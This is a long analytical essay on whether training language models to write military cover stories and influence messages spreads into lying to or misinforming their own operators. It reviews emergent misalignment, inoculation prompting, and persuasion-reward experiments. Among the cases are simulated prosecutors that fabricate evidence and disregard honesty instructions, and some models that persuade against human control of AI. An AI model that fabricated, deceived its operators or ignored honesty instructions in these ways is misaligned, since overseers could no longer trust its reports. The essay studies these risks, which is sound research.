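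The experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues is the closest published test to training on cover stories, and its result suggests a trade-off for military developers. They found the most misalignment when the model still represented the truth, and a deception planner needs a model that keeps track of the real plan while it writes the false one. Training the model to believe the cover story would reduce that risk, but the model might then present the story to the planner as fact. These implications are inferences from an experiment on trivia and news, which used only LoRA fine-tuning and did not test models that reason before answering.

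### From bad advice to cover stories

None of these experiments trains a model to deceive a third party on its user's behalf. In Betley and colleagues' data, a programmer asks for help and receives code that can hurt him. In Hu and colleagues' data, a parent asks about an allergic reaction and receives advice that could kill the child. In both, the answer harms the person who asked. The military equivalent would be training a model to mislead its operators, and the experiments show that this habit spreads from one subject to another. They don't test whether a habit of misleading targets would spread to operators.

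The calculation about honest and deceptive speakers shows why the difference could matter. An honest and competent assistant would hardly ever give the parent that advice, so each example is strong evidence of a bad speaker. A loyal staff officer, however, writes cover stories all the time. If the training example includes the order and the real plan, the false press notice is almost no evidence that its writer would lie to his own commander. Defenders of the broad view can reply that the pattern inside the model may be too crude to reflect this distinction. Vetter and colleagues found features for deception and manipulation, and nobody has shown that these distinguish between deceiving a commander and deceiving his enemy.

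The case for a narrow effect is also weaker if the training data leaves out the orders, which might be classified. The examples would then resemble those of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, in which a falsehood simply follows a request. The broad view is most plausible for data like this.

DeceptionBench, like MASK, does not separate lies told to the party the model serves from lies told on that party's behalf. In one scenario, the model plays a job candidate and invents a competing offer to get a higher salary from a personnel manager. In another, it reassures a retailer about faulty goods on behalf of the supplier. Both lies benefit the party the model represents, so a rise in the total deception rate is not all spillover.

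*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to the case of lying for an employer. It tested models that had a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. Training that favoured the company did not significantly increase deception. After training on examples graded for deception, the models' lies succeeded more often but were not clearly more frequent. The study covered only a few open models and a modest number of conversations, so it could have missed a moderate increase. A model that lies to headquarters staff no more often than before could still do more damage if it has become better at lying.

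The age and size of the models are another reason for caution. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 all date from 2024, and none of these experiments fine-tunes one of the strongest models of 2026. It is unclear whether stronger models are more susceptible. Betley and colleagues found that they were, with GPT-4.1 worse than GPT-4o. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their two newest models had the smallest overall shifts. But deception in one of those two, Gemma 4, rose about as much as in older models. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also misaligned a Qwen3.6 model, released in April 2026, with wrong arithmetic.

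For some military uses, small open models are also the right ones to study. A model on a tactical unit's offline laptop would be about the size of those that Hu and colleagues tested. The unit or its contractor would probably fine-tune it with the same low-compute method, LoRA, and the soldiers using it would have few other sources to check its answers against.

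## The view that authorised deception stays within its task

The opposing view is that a model can learn to write cover stories and stay as honest as before with the officers who order them. On this view, a fine-tuned model learns the motive that best explains its training examples and carries it into other tasks. An assistant that gives flawed code to a trusting programmer appears to mean him harm, so a model trained on such examples may mean harm elsewhere too. An assistant that writes a false press notice for a planner who asked for it and explained its purpose appears to be a capable subordinate, and a model can come to resemble that assistant just by getting better at writing such notices.

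Everyday use gives the view some support. General-purpose assistants write villains' speeches for novelists and argue either side of a debate on request, and few users would expect this to make the assistants lie about a train timetable.

The view also fits the invented calculation about honest and deceptive speakers. There, each example multiplies the odds of a deceptive speaker by 20, and a legitimate order lowers that factor to about 1. But the factor has to fall almost exactly to 1. At 1.001, 6,000 examples would multiply the odds by about 400 and raise the chance of a deceptive speaker from 1% to about 80%. Fine-tuning does not literally count evidence like this, but the calculation shows that the order has to account for the false text almost completely for the view to hold.

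### Insecure code on request

The best-known evidence for the view is a control experiment from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues took the insecure code that had made GPT-4o misaligned and changed only the requests, so that users asked for code with security holes and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Models fine-tuned on this version did not misbehave in the same way. The article gives no separate rate of misbehaviour for them, but the rate for the original version was about 20%.

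Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested models trained on the same control data. They found no misalignment under the default system prompt, but a little returned when the system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. The models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the explanation, so they had learned the task without the change in general behaviour, as the view predicts.

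Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent a model perceives in its training data matters more than the content. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the control "a striking result" and saw it as evidence that fine-tuning, loosely speaking, works out which motives would have produced an output and then strengthens them. Another thought this explanation treated the model too much like a person. That referee suggested that the classroom requests may have acted as "strong contextual anchors", and that the model may simply have responded to harmless cues in one dataset and their absence in the other.

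In reply, the researchers cited the "toxic persona" features that OpenAI had found inside misaligned models, and misalignment caused by bad advice in other subjects. This is a good answer to the objection that the misaligned models have no persona, but it doesn't explain why the control models lack one. Replying to a different point, they noted that the two datasets contain the same code and differ only in the users' prompts. That rules out the vocabulary of the code as the cause, but the model may have inferred a good purpose or just reacted to words such as "class".

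This difference matters to an armed force because any clear and credible order should protect models that infer purposes. If models react to cues instead, the protection depends on the order's exact words and could fail when they change.

The control also differs from military deception in who receives the harmful text. A user who asks for insecure code for a class knows what he is getting, as does a planner who orders a cover story. But the cover story then goes to the enemy's intelligence service, which believes it, and the class involves no such recipient. A closer control would have users ask for insecure code to plant in somebody else's system, and Betley and colleagues did not run one. Their main measure was also the rate of misaligned answers to open questions, so the control shows that training on requested insecure code does not produce a malicious model, but not whether the model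 stayed honest with its users.

The same file is slightly reassuring about prompting. According to one referee's summary, the misalignment did not appear when the researchers put examples of insecure code in the model's input instead of fine-tuning the model on them.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In October 2025, two groups working separately showed that the same protection works outside the classroom example. Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. In this method, the developer adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then uses the trained model without that instruction. The behaviour appears less often than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

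Tan and colleagues illustrate this by fine-tuning models on correct answers to arithmetic problems, all written in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns to use both. When the training data included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English.

The effect was large in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When the test prompt told it only to be a helpful assistant and to be concise, the model inoculated against Spanish answered in English capitals 75% of the time, compared with 2% for a model trained without inoculation. A model inoculated against capitals answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time, compared with 0%. Without the request to be concise, the 75% fell to 35%.

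Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, which contained the insecure code, answers that exploit the way they are scored, and odd opinions on matters of taste such as art and music. Without the instruction, all three made GPT-4.1 misaligned. With it, misalignment fell substantially for all three. They describe it as almost completely gone, though the inoculated models still very occasionally gave a misaligned answer. The models kept the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code when nobody had asked for it. The method also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and on Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

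The models still wrote insecure code unprompted, which should worry a military buyer. The instruction had described general malice and suppressed it, but writing insecure code became part of the models' ordinary behaviour. If the same happened with cover stories, a model could remain pleasant and apparently loyal while still giving false reasons for convoy movements to anyone who asked, including a supply sergeant.

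The dataset of odd tastes is a problem for the strongest form of the view. An answer expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos neither harms nor deceives anyone, yet fine-tuning on such answers produced misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers ill will from the data anyway. If so, a model may infer a motive from its training data that its developers would never have guessed, and they could not be sure what it would infer from a few thousand cover stories.

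### Motive or surprise

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" supplies a malicious motive and no legitimate purpose, so it is not an authorisation. If a model simply adopted whatever motive its training data implied, this instruction should have made it worse.

Tan and colleagues explain the result by how surprising the training examples are to the model. Fine-tuning reduces −log p, which is large when the model finds the desired output improbable. Suppose that a model asked about a convoy would give a false account one time in 1,000. Its loss on a false account is then −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, and training has to change the model a great deal. If the input includes an instruction to lie and the model already obeys it half the time, the loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.7. There is much less left to learn, and so less pressure on the model to become a liar in general. (These numbers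 are invented.)

Wichers and colleagues turn a similar idea into a rough formula:

change in the behaviour without the instruction = k × (D − E)

Here D is how often the behaviour appears in the training data, E is how often the untrained model shows it when given the instruction, and k is the share of the change that carries over to inputs without the instruction. In a test of 32 combinations of trait and instruction on GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

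Suppose every training example is a falsehood, so D is 100%, and k is 1. If the untrained model lies 90% of the time when an officer orders it to, fine-tuning with the order included should raise lying without an order by 10 percentage points. If the order is missing from the data, E is only the model's ordinary rate of lying, say 5%, and the rise should be 95 points. If the order is included but the untrained model refuses it four times out of five, E is 20% and the rise should be 80 points.

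The last case is the most troubling for armed forces. They may fine-tune a model for deception because it refuses to write deceptive texts when asked, and the formula implies that an order protects such a model least. The safest candidate would be a model that already writes decent cover stories on request and needs only practice in the style. This is an inference from a rough formula, and Wichers and colleagues do not claim that it predicts every case. In one of their experiments, the instructions protected the model even though none of them had made it misbehave before training.

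The surprise explanation helps the view in one respect, because the model would not need to believe that the deception was justified. The order would only need to make the false text expected. But the explanation also removes much of the view's appeal. On this explanation, the model stays candid because training changed it little, and an unjust order that it readily obeyed would preserve its candour as well as a lawful one.

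### How far the wording matters

Wichers and colleagues tried inoculation in four settings, and two of them are close to the military case.

In one experiment on influence, researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2 on about 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They chose replies that were both persuasive and abusive, aiming to teach the model the persuasion without the abuse. When the training prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply, the model was less abusive on ordinary prompts, and a language model graded its replies as slightly more persuasive. Four of the five instructions they tried worked. So a developer can, at least in this case, separate a persuasive skill from an unwanted habit that always accompanies it in the data.

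The other experiment, on flattery, comes closest to testing honesty toward operators. They fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on conversations in which a user gives the correct answer to a number theory problem and the model praises the user and confirms the answer. Because the user was always right in the training data, the model learned to agree with users who were wrong. Training the model with an instruction that the user's answer was correct reduced this agreement in most cases. Instructions to praise the user mostly did not. They led the model to praise mistaken users less, but it still told them that they were right.

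In both papers, the effect depended on the exact wording of the instruction. The first two rows below come from Tan and colleagues, and the last two from Wichers and colleagues.

| Unwanted behaviour | Instruction that reduced it | Similar instruction that worked poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment after insecure code | A statement that the model's code often has a subtle error | Nearly the same statement, without the mention of errors |
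| A preference for owls, picked up from lists of numbers | Statements of love for owls, or of hatred for them | A statement of love for birds |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | "Respond as if the above solution is correct" |
| Abusive replies | A request for a very mean and disrespectful reply | A request for a reply that would trigger a moderation system |

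The first row matters most for military data. An order that reads "draft a notice for the local press about the convoy" resembles the instruction that did not work, because it describes the task without mentioning that the notice is false. The order would probably have to say so, but military paperwork often uses vaguer wording. The owl result is harder to explain. Hating owls is the opposite of the trait, so the instruction seems to have worked because it contained the word "owls", not because of its meaning. That is closer to the sceptical referee's account of cues than to an inference about motives.

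Wichers and colleagues give developers a way to choose among instructions before training, by trying each one on the untrained model and preferring those that most strongly provoke the unwanted behaviour. How strongly an instruction did so correlated with its later success, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90 across four cases. This is a useful guide, but in the flattery experiment three instructions that strongly provoked agreement still gave poor protection against flattery.

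A developer might instead fine-tune a model on unexplained falsehoods and then tell it to be honest with its operators. Wichers and colleagues tested the equivalent by adding a safety instruction only after training, and most inoculation instructions, which are given during training, worked better. An armed force that wanted this protection would need to include the orders to deceive in the training data from the start.

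Inoculation also has drawbacks. Preliminary experiments suggested that its protection weakens as training goes on. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of the six models they checked more willing to misbehave when a user asked, and one of the two also became more compliant with harmful requests in general. A deception planner might accept that, but it would help anyone else who got hold of the model.

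### Falsehoods that did not spread

The most direct evidence that false statements can stay within their task comes from an experiment that two researchers published informally in 2026. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 400 blog posts, told it that the user had written each one, and required it to reason about the user's gender and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time, sometimes after reasoning that pointed to the right answer. The researchers then fine-tuned some copies of the model on its wrong conclusions and others on its right ones. For a stricter comparison, they also made two versions of the 284 correct transcripts, one unchanged and one with only the final answer reversed.

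They then tested the copies on unrelated material, mainly 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. A language model scored the answers for official framing and for evasion. Four of the copies used official framing about 14 percentage points less than the untrained model, but the change was the same whether a copy had learned true or false conclusions. The result held for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Reinforcement learning and training on matched pairs of answers gave similar results.

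One objection is that the model may not have known its conclusions were false, and so had learned to make an error rather than to lie. The researchers therefore sampled 16 answers per post and kept those that were persuasive but wrong, which left 34 examples. They then checked whether the model's activations still held the right answer. A simple classifier recovered the true gender from the activations for about 25 of the 34 (74%). The copy trained on these examples was the most dishonest of the four compared on the censorship questions, and the only one that used official framing more. However, the effect was weak, and MASK scores did not change.

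The experiment gives the view only limited support. The lies were about one narrow subject, the training set had 34 examples compared with the 6,000 that Betley and colleagues used, and the researchers did not run all of their tests on that copy. The 74% is also only modest evidence that the model knew better, since a guess between two genders is right half the time. The researchers suggest that the training may have been too limited, or that ordinary training had already given the model plenty of practice at not saying what it knows.

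The null result also has to be weighed against the broad misalignment that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found after training a different Qwen model on harmless falsehoods. The two findings may be compatible, because misalignment in their experiments tended to rise with the severity of the errors, and a plausible mistake about a blogger's gender is mild. Good cover stories are also plausible, so they would fall at the safer end. However, misalignment was worse when the model still held the truth, which suggests that training on cover stories could be riskier.

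The gender experiment included the closest thing yet to an order to deceive. In one version, the prompt cast the model as a deceiver who knew the truth about the author, and told it to build the most convincing case for the false answer without ever admitting it. In another, the prompt described a neutral expert. The results did not differ in a consistent direction. This is weak evidence either way, because the false conclusions had hardly spread in the first place, so there was little spread for the deceiver prompt to prevent. A test of authorisation needs a set of deceptive texts that does damage when the deception is not authorised.

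### Bluffing games

Games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us involve a different kind of authorised deception. Some players have secret roles and must lie to the others to win, and everyone accepts this when they join. The permission is as clear as any military order, and it covers particular opponents for the length of a match.

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. In each match, two "imposters" tried to eliminate six "crewmates" without being found out. Twelve models played 1,152 matches in both roles. Models won between 36.5% and 70.8% of their matches as imposter, and those that did well as imposters also tended to do well as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71), so most of the skill seems to be general ability at the game. The most successful imposters often pretended to work on crewmates' tasks, about 12.6 times per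 match for the three best models compared with 1.9 for the three worst, but they were not the ones that talked most.

Ahn and colleagues did not train any of the twelve models to deceive. The only model they fine-tuned was a crewmate that learned to catch imposters, and they limit their conclusions to the game. They also review earlier work on Werewolf, Mafia and similar games, which found, for example, that stronger models persuade better and that imposters prefer vague statements to outright lies. None of the results they summarise concerns how honest a model is once the game is over. The games are a promising place to test the view, but the results so far provide little evidence about it. A researcher could fine-tune a model on transcripts of winning imposters and then give it the MASK questions that supply the facts in the prompt.

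### What a military authorisation would have to do

The evidence for this view comes from classroom requests, blunt instructions to be evil and one null result. Its defenders still have to show that a military order works the same way, and the experiments suggest several ways it might differ.

The order has to mean something to the model. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice", and then fine-tuned it on German answers with that sentence as the inoculation. The sentence kept the model from speaking German in another role, but had no effect without the earlier training. In a second version of the experiment, the name had a much weaker effect than a direct description of the trait. An operation's code name or a reference to a planning annex would probably mean nothing to a model that had never seen it. Plain words such as "this notice is false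 and is meant for the enemy's intelligence service" would be safer.

The order also has to stay in the data, although planners might remove it for secrecy and contractors might discard it to save space. Tan and colleagues cite a study by Azarbal and colleagues in which removing explanatory context from the training data led to more cheating on tests. It is unknown how many orders could safely be removed from a dataset. In the Peer Review File, Betley and colleagues add that the OpenAI work put the threshold at 75% of the data for insecure code but only 25% for bad medical advice, so the limit seems to vary a lot with the subject.

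Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty, because both papers on inoculation tested only fine-tuning on finished examples. Azarbal and colleagues have applied a related method, called recontextualisation, to reinforcement learning. The model answers one prompt, and the developers then train it on those answers as if it had been given a different prompt, such as one that asks for the misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues report that this can reduce cheating. For influence work, the model might write messages in response to an ordinary request and then be trained on them as if it had been given an order that permits falsehoods. Nobody appears to have tried this with messages rewarded for changing beliefs.

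The view still needs a direct test of candour. Tan and colleagues checked their inoculated models for general knowledge, scientific reasoning and refusal of harmful requests, and Wichers and colleagues checked theirs for flattery. Neither group reports a test in which a model knows a fact, has a reason to hide it and is questioned by its operator. Researchers could run one by fine-tuning four copies of a model. Three would be trained on the same cover stories, the first with a plain order attached, the second with an irrelevant sentence of the same length and the third with nothing added. The fourth would be trained on truthful press notices. If the view is right, the copy trained with the order should answer a staff officer's questions as honestly as the copy trained on truthful notices. If it were no more honest than the copy trained with the irrelevant sentence, the authorisation would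 have made no difference.

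## The view that rewarding influence weakens a model's hold on facts

The first two views differ on whether a model that knows the truth will tell it to its operators. A third view is that the model may no longer know the truth.

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for changing the beliefs of a simulated audience. The model has limited real evidence but can always invent more, and invented evidence also changes the audience's beliefs. Training therefore makes invention more common. The model states invented facts as confidently as real ones, and its reward never depends on telling them apart, so it gradually loses the ability to do so. A staff officer then asks what the record shows, and the model gives him one of its inventions, mistaking it for fact.

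A model with a weakened hold on facts misinforms its operators even though it is honest with them, since it believes what it tells them. Training it to be more candid would not help. An order authorising the deception might not help either, since an order can at best keep a model from becoming a liar in general, and a model can misinform its operators without being a liar.

The view applies mainly to reinforcement learning. A model that writes press notices from a planner's order has both the true plan and the false story, and it isn't rewarded for confusing them.

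### Prosecutors rewarded for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this kind of training on 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The cases come from a dataset by Cheng and colleagues, and each has a fixed list of evidence. One model plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. Another, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, plays the juror and sees only a case summary and the prosecutor's speeches. The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

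The researchers trained two small prosecutors, versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 of the cases and kept 100 for testing. The reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and r_f is a score for writing in the required format. As in the example of the simulated villager, the reward doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

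Neutral jurors started with a belief in guilt of 0.5, while stubborn jurors started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. After 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn jurors' belief had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The trained prosecutors therefore left stubborn jurors about 96% sure of guilt on average.

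They did this partly by inventing evidence. Against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every game against that juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games for a prosecutor trained against the neutral juror.

In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. The prosecutor's first speech relied mostly on the record and brought the stubborn juror to 45%. The juror explained that the case still lacked an eyewitness or a confession. The prosecutor identified this gap in its next round of reasoning, then cited a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from the pub where the men had met. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed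 before 1913.

The model never described the note as an invention in its reasoning. It went from working out what evidence would convince the juror to presenting that evidence as found. If a model did the same when writing a campaign assessment, it would report the signs of success a colonel hoped to see as signs it had observed. This is an inference, since the prosecutors never wrote reports for their own side.

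The setting rewarded inventing evidence unusually well. Wei and colleagues told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed would always be true, so even the stubborn juror doubted the defendant's guilt but never the evidence. A foreign audience would be less trusting, and a simulated audience that could check claims would reward invention less. But operators are often in the juror's position. A staff officer who asks a model to summarise a long file usually assumes that the file contains what the model cites.

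The prosecutors were also told to be honest about what they presented, so training rewarded them for ignoring that instruction. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, in which the training data includes instructions to produce the unwanted behaviour. This setup may have done more damage than training with an open order to deceive, because the model practised disregarding a request for honesty. The researchers mention inoculation prompting among earlier remedies but did not try it, so the experiment doesn't show how the same reward would affect a model that had permission to make things up.

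They then put the trained prosecutors into two new roles without further training. As a seller, the model tried to persuade a buyer to view a house, and it knew the truth about five features such as a garage. As a nutritionist, it tried to persuade a patient to change his habits, and it knew which of five claims about energy were true. Both models made up substantially more claims than they had before training, and the larger model made up more than twice as many. The nutritionist's inventions are more worrying for an operator, because the model is supposed to be helping the patient. But the nutrition game had only 28 versions, and the model's job in both roles was still to persuade.

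Wei and colleagues also sorted persuasion into 42 strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 not, and measured how often each went with a higher final belief in the juror across 8,800 games, controlling for differences between cases and between prompts. False information, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the most successful. Some acceptable strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favor them over the unacceptable ones.

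### Questions about the model's own inventions

The claim that training weakens the model's hold on facts rests on a separate test, the closest found to a test of honesty outside the persuasive role. For each prosecutor, Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from the model before training, 100 from halfway through and 100 from the end. They showed each version of the model the case background, the evidence list and one of the claims, and asked whether the claim was true. The right answer was always "false". In a variation, the model read the transcript of its own trial up to just before the invented claim, where the judge interrupted with the same question and the model had to answer truthfully for the court record.

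Given the same fabrications, versions with more training accepted more of them as true. Every version also made more mistakes when questioned in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fabricate because they fail to recognise the fabrication, not because they are deliberately deceiving.

The result is striking because the evidence list was in the prompt, so the model only had to compare a sentence with the list and did not have to remember anything. Staff officers would want a model to do the same when they ask it to check a draft against its sources.

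However, there are several reasons to be careful about this result. The most serious is that every claim in the test was false. A model that had simply become more inclined to answer "true" would produce the same pattern without losing any ability to tell real evidence from invented evidence. Adding an equal number of real evidence items to the test would have settled this. An officer would get wrong answers in either case, but a bias toward "true" would be a simpler fault and probably easier to correct.

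A wrong answer could also be a lie. Training had rewarded these models for securing convictions, and a model might keep supporting the prosecution even after it stopped playing the prosecutor. The researchers treat the answer to a plain question as the model's belief, as MASK does, but they cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model was mistaken or still arguing for a conviction.

Some of the test items may be flawed. The published example comes from the 1804 trial of a man who killed another during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, and the claim being tested is that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. The researchers told the model they used to find fabrications not to count statements that something was absent, so by that rule the example should not have been in the set.

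Wei and colleagues also leave unclear how much worse a model became at judging its own latest work. As training went on, its inventions grew cruder, which made them easier for any given version of the model to spot, but the model also became worse at spotting inventions. They report both trends but don't say which was stronger. They also didn't test the trained models on general knowledge or on MASK, so the evidence for a weaker hold on facts covers only facts about a case the model had argued or was reading about.

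Even so, this is the only experiment discussed so far in which a model was trained purely for influence and then asked plain questions. The result is in the direction the view predicts, and an armed force that trained a model against a simulated audience would have good reason to repeat the test without its flaws.

### What each remedy gained and cost

The researchers tried several ways to keep the prosecutors persuasive while reducing their use of the 11 unacceptable strategies, which include falsehood and coercion such as threats. The table gives the change in the number of these strategies per game, first for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and then for the 8-billion one. The figures in the first three rows are from before reinforcement learning.

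| Remedy | Change in unacceptable strategies | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listing permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt | −6.2%, −13.8% | The gain faded during reinforcement learning |
| The list, plus fine-tuning on the model's own clean games | −19.2%, −27.2% | The gain faded during reinforcement learning |
| The list, plus fine-tuning on clean games by GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1%, −16.4% | The gain faded, though the models stayed better than untreated ones |
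| The list, plus a penalty in the reward | −56.7%, −55.3% | Belief shift rose by only 27.3% and 26.0% |
| The list, the GPT-5.4-mini games and the penalty | −72.1%, −60.5% | Belief shift rose by only 31.0% and 48.5% |
| Training the model to recognise fabrications | Almost none | The model kept inventing |

Instructions alone did little to prevent forbidden strategies. In one game, the smaller prosecutor model wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid false claims and every other forbidden strategy, then gave a letter a date and a history of verification that appear nowhere in the evidence. Fine-tuning on 614 games free of unacceptable strategies improved the models' initial behavior, but they soon went back to their old methods once they were rewarded only for changing beliefs.

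The penalty worked better because it changed what the model was rewarded for. It took 0.3 off the reward for each unacceptable strategy that appeared in a game. Leaving format aside, a prosecutor that moved the stubborn juror from 0.10 to 0.96 with three such strategies would get 0.86 − 0.90, or −0.04. One that reached only 0.50 without any would get 0.40. The penalty also made the models less persuasive than the reward without it, which had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger.

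Falsehood was harder to remove than coercion. This may be partly because the penalty applies to each type of strategy rather than to each claim, so once a prosecutor has invented one piece of evidence, inventing more does not increase the penalty. Wei and colleagues do not suggest this explanation.

Persuasion did not always require invented facts. In the stolen-clothes case, a prosecutor trained with the clean games and the penalty kept much closer to the record, and it brought the stubborn juror to 35% after one speech and 82% after two. Psychological operations that follow truth-based doctrine could accept this kind of trade-off. But the penalised models did not become significantly better at recognising fabrications, so a model that invents less for foreign audiences might still confirm an invented fact when a staff officer asks about it.

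Alongside the persuasion reward, the researchers trained the models to sort true claims about a case from false ones. The models became nearly perfect at identifying invented claims, but the number of unacceptable strategies they used per game barely changed. Recognizing false claims and inventing them therefore seem to be separate abilities, and developers can protect the first while rewarding the second.

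This considerably weakens the view, at least as a prediction that the damage is unavoidable. A planner might want this kind of model, one that invents freely for the enemy and can tell the planner afterwards which parts are false. But the model's inventions would then be deliberate lies, which brings back the dispute between the first two views about whether a practised liar stays honest with its own side. The researchers tested recognition only on claims from Old Bailey cases, so the result might not extend to an intelligence summary.

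Military developers could also change what counts as an invention. Doctrine calls for a deception story to be consistent across every channel the enemy might check, so an unplanned detail could expose the whole operation. A developer could therefore replace the evidence list with the approved story and penalise every claim outside it. The model would then have to keep track of what was in its file, which is the skill that seemed to decay in the experiment. But it would be tracking the story rather than the truth, and nobody appears to have tested whether it could still report the truth to its operators after such training.

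The measurements seem sound for their purpose. Human annotators checked 30 games and agreed with 95% of the automatic verdicts on unacceptable strategies. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 behaved much like the smaller models, and the remedies ranked similarly when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced the original juror model. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated jurors may not respond as people do and that they did not examine larger models.

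They also found that their best small models balanced persuasion and fair play about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did in the same game. An influence staff with access to a strong commercial model might therefore gain little from this kind of training, but a unit working on an offline laptop can't use those models.

### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

The Old Bailey experiment used a strong reward and ran until the juror was nearly certain. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a gentler method on tasks closer to influence work. Their models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version that the majority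 preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each version.

They trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,000 items per task and tested them on new items. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, in percentage points above 50%. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

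| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Flagged messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3 | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama 3.1 | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen3 | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama 3.1 | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen3 | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama 3.1 | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False content rose in five of the six cases. The largest rise, for Qwen3 on social media, was the 188.6% that the paper's summary highlights. That percentage is large because the starting rate was low, and even after training fewer than one post in twenty was flagged.

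The summary also mismatches the figures in two of its trade-offs. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales against a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the summary combines one model's gain with the other model's disinformation. Matching the figures correctly doesn't change the direction of the finding, but it makes the election trade-off slightly worse, with disinformation up 26.2% instead of 22.3%.

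Llama's social media posts are an exception. They became more popular while their disinformation fell by 28.9%, so rewarding influence does not always make a model fabricate more. Llama had started with far more false posts than Qwen3, so the audience may have been rejecting some of its clumsier errors, but this is a guess.

The inventions were also much smaller than a forged confession. One post about a bombing in Quetta said 80 people had died, while the news article reported at least 78. A pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. An officer would probably question surveillance video from a Victorian pub, but could easily miss errors this small in a staff report.

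El and Zou checked one of their results with human participants, who compared pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is some evidence that what a model learns from a simulated audience can work on a real one, at least for consumer goods.

Their experiment supports only the first half of the view. The models made up more in most cases, even when told to stay truthful, but the researchers never asked them afterwards which of their claims were true.

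### Fine-tuning for persuasion and propaganda

If rewarding a model for changing beliefs is what makes it less accurate, a model that learns persuasion from finished examples should stay accurate. The results in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) fit this fairly well. Extra training that made models more persuasive also made their messages denser with information and tended to make them less accurate. Fine-tuning on examples raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points but did not significantly improve persuasion (a rise of 0.26 points).

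That is one of the few findings that showed little harm, although the training also brought little benefit. Accuracy can also fall without training. Among the most persuasive models, the most persuasive prompt encouraged them to use information, but it significantly reduced the share of accurate claims. A plausible explanation is that a model asked for more facts than it has will make some up. All of these figures describe claims made while persuading, so they are not direct evidence about a model's answers to its operators.

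Fine-tuning on persuasive examples can spread in another way. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters after training on harmless persuasion data. The researchers measured how often the model tried to persuade people when nobody had asked it to:

| Topic | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless matters of opinion | 59% | 72% |
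| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful claims | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial questions | 78% | 77% |

The rise was small on plainly harmful claims, and there was none on controversial questions. The jump on conspiracy theories is harder to dismiss, because the training data contained nothing harmful. For operators, the habit of advocacy may matter more than the topic. An officer who asks whether to continue a campaign needs an even-handed answer, but a model that has learned to argue might make the case for only one side. Every sentence in its answer could be true, so a test for false statements would miss the problem.

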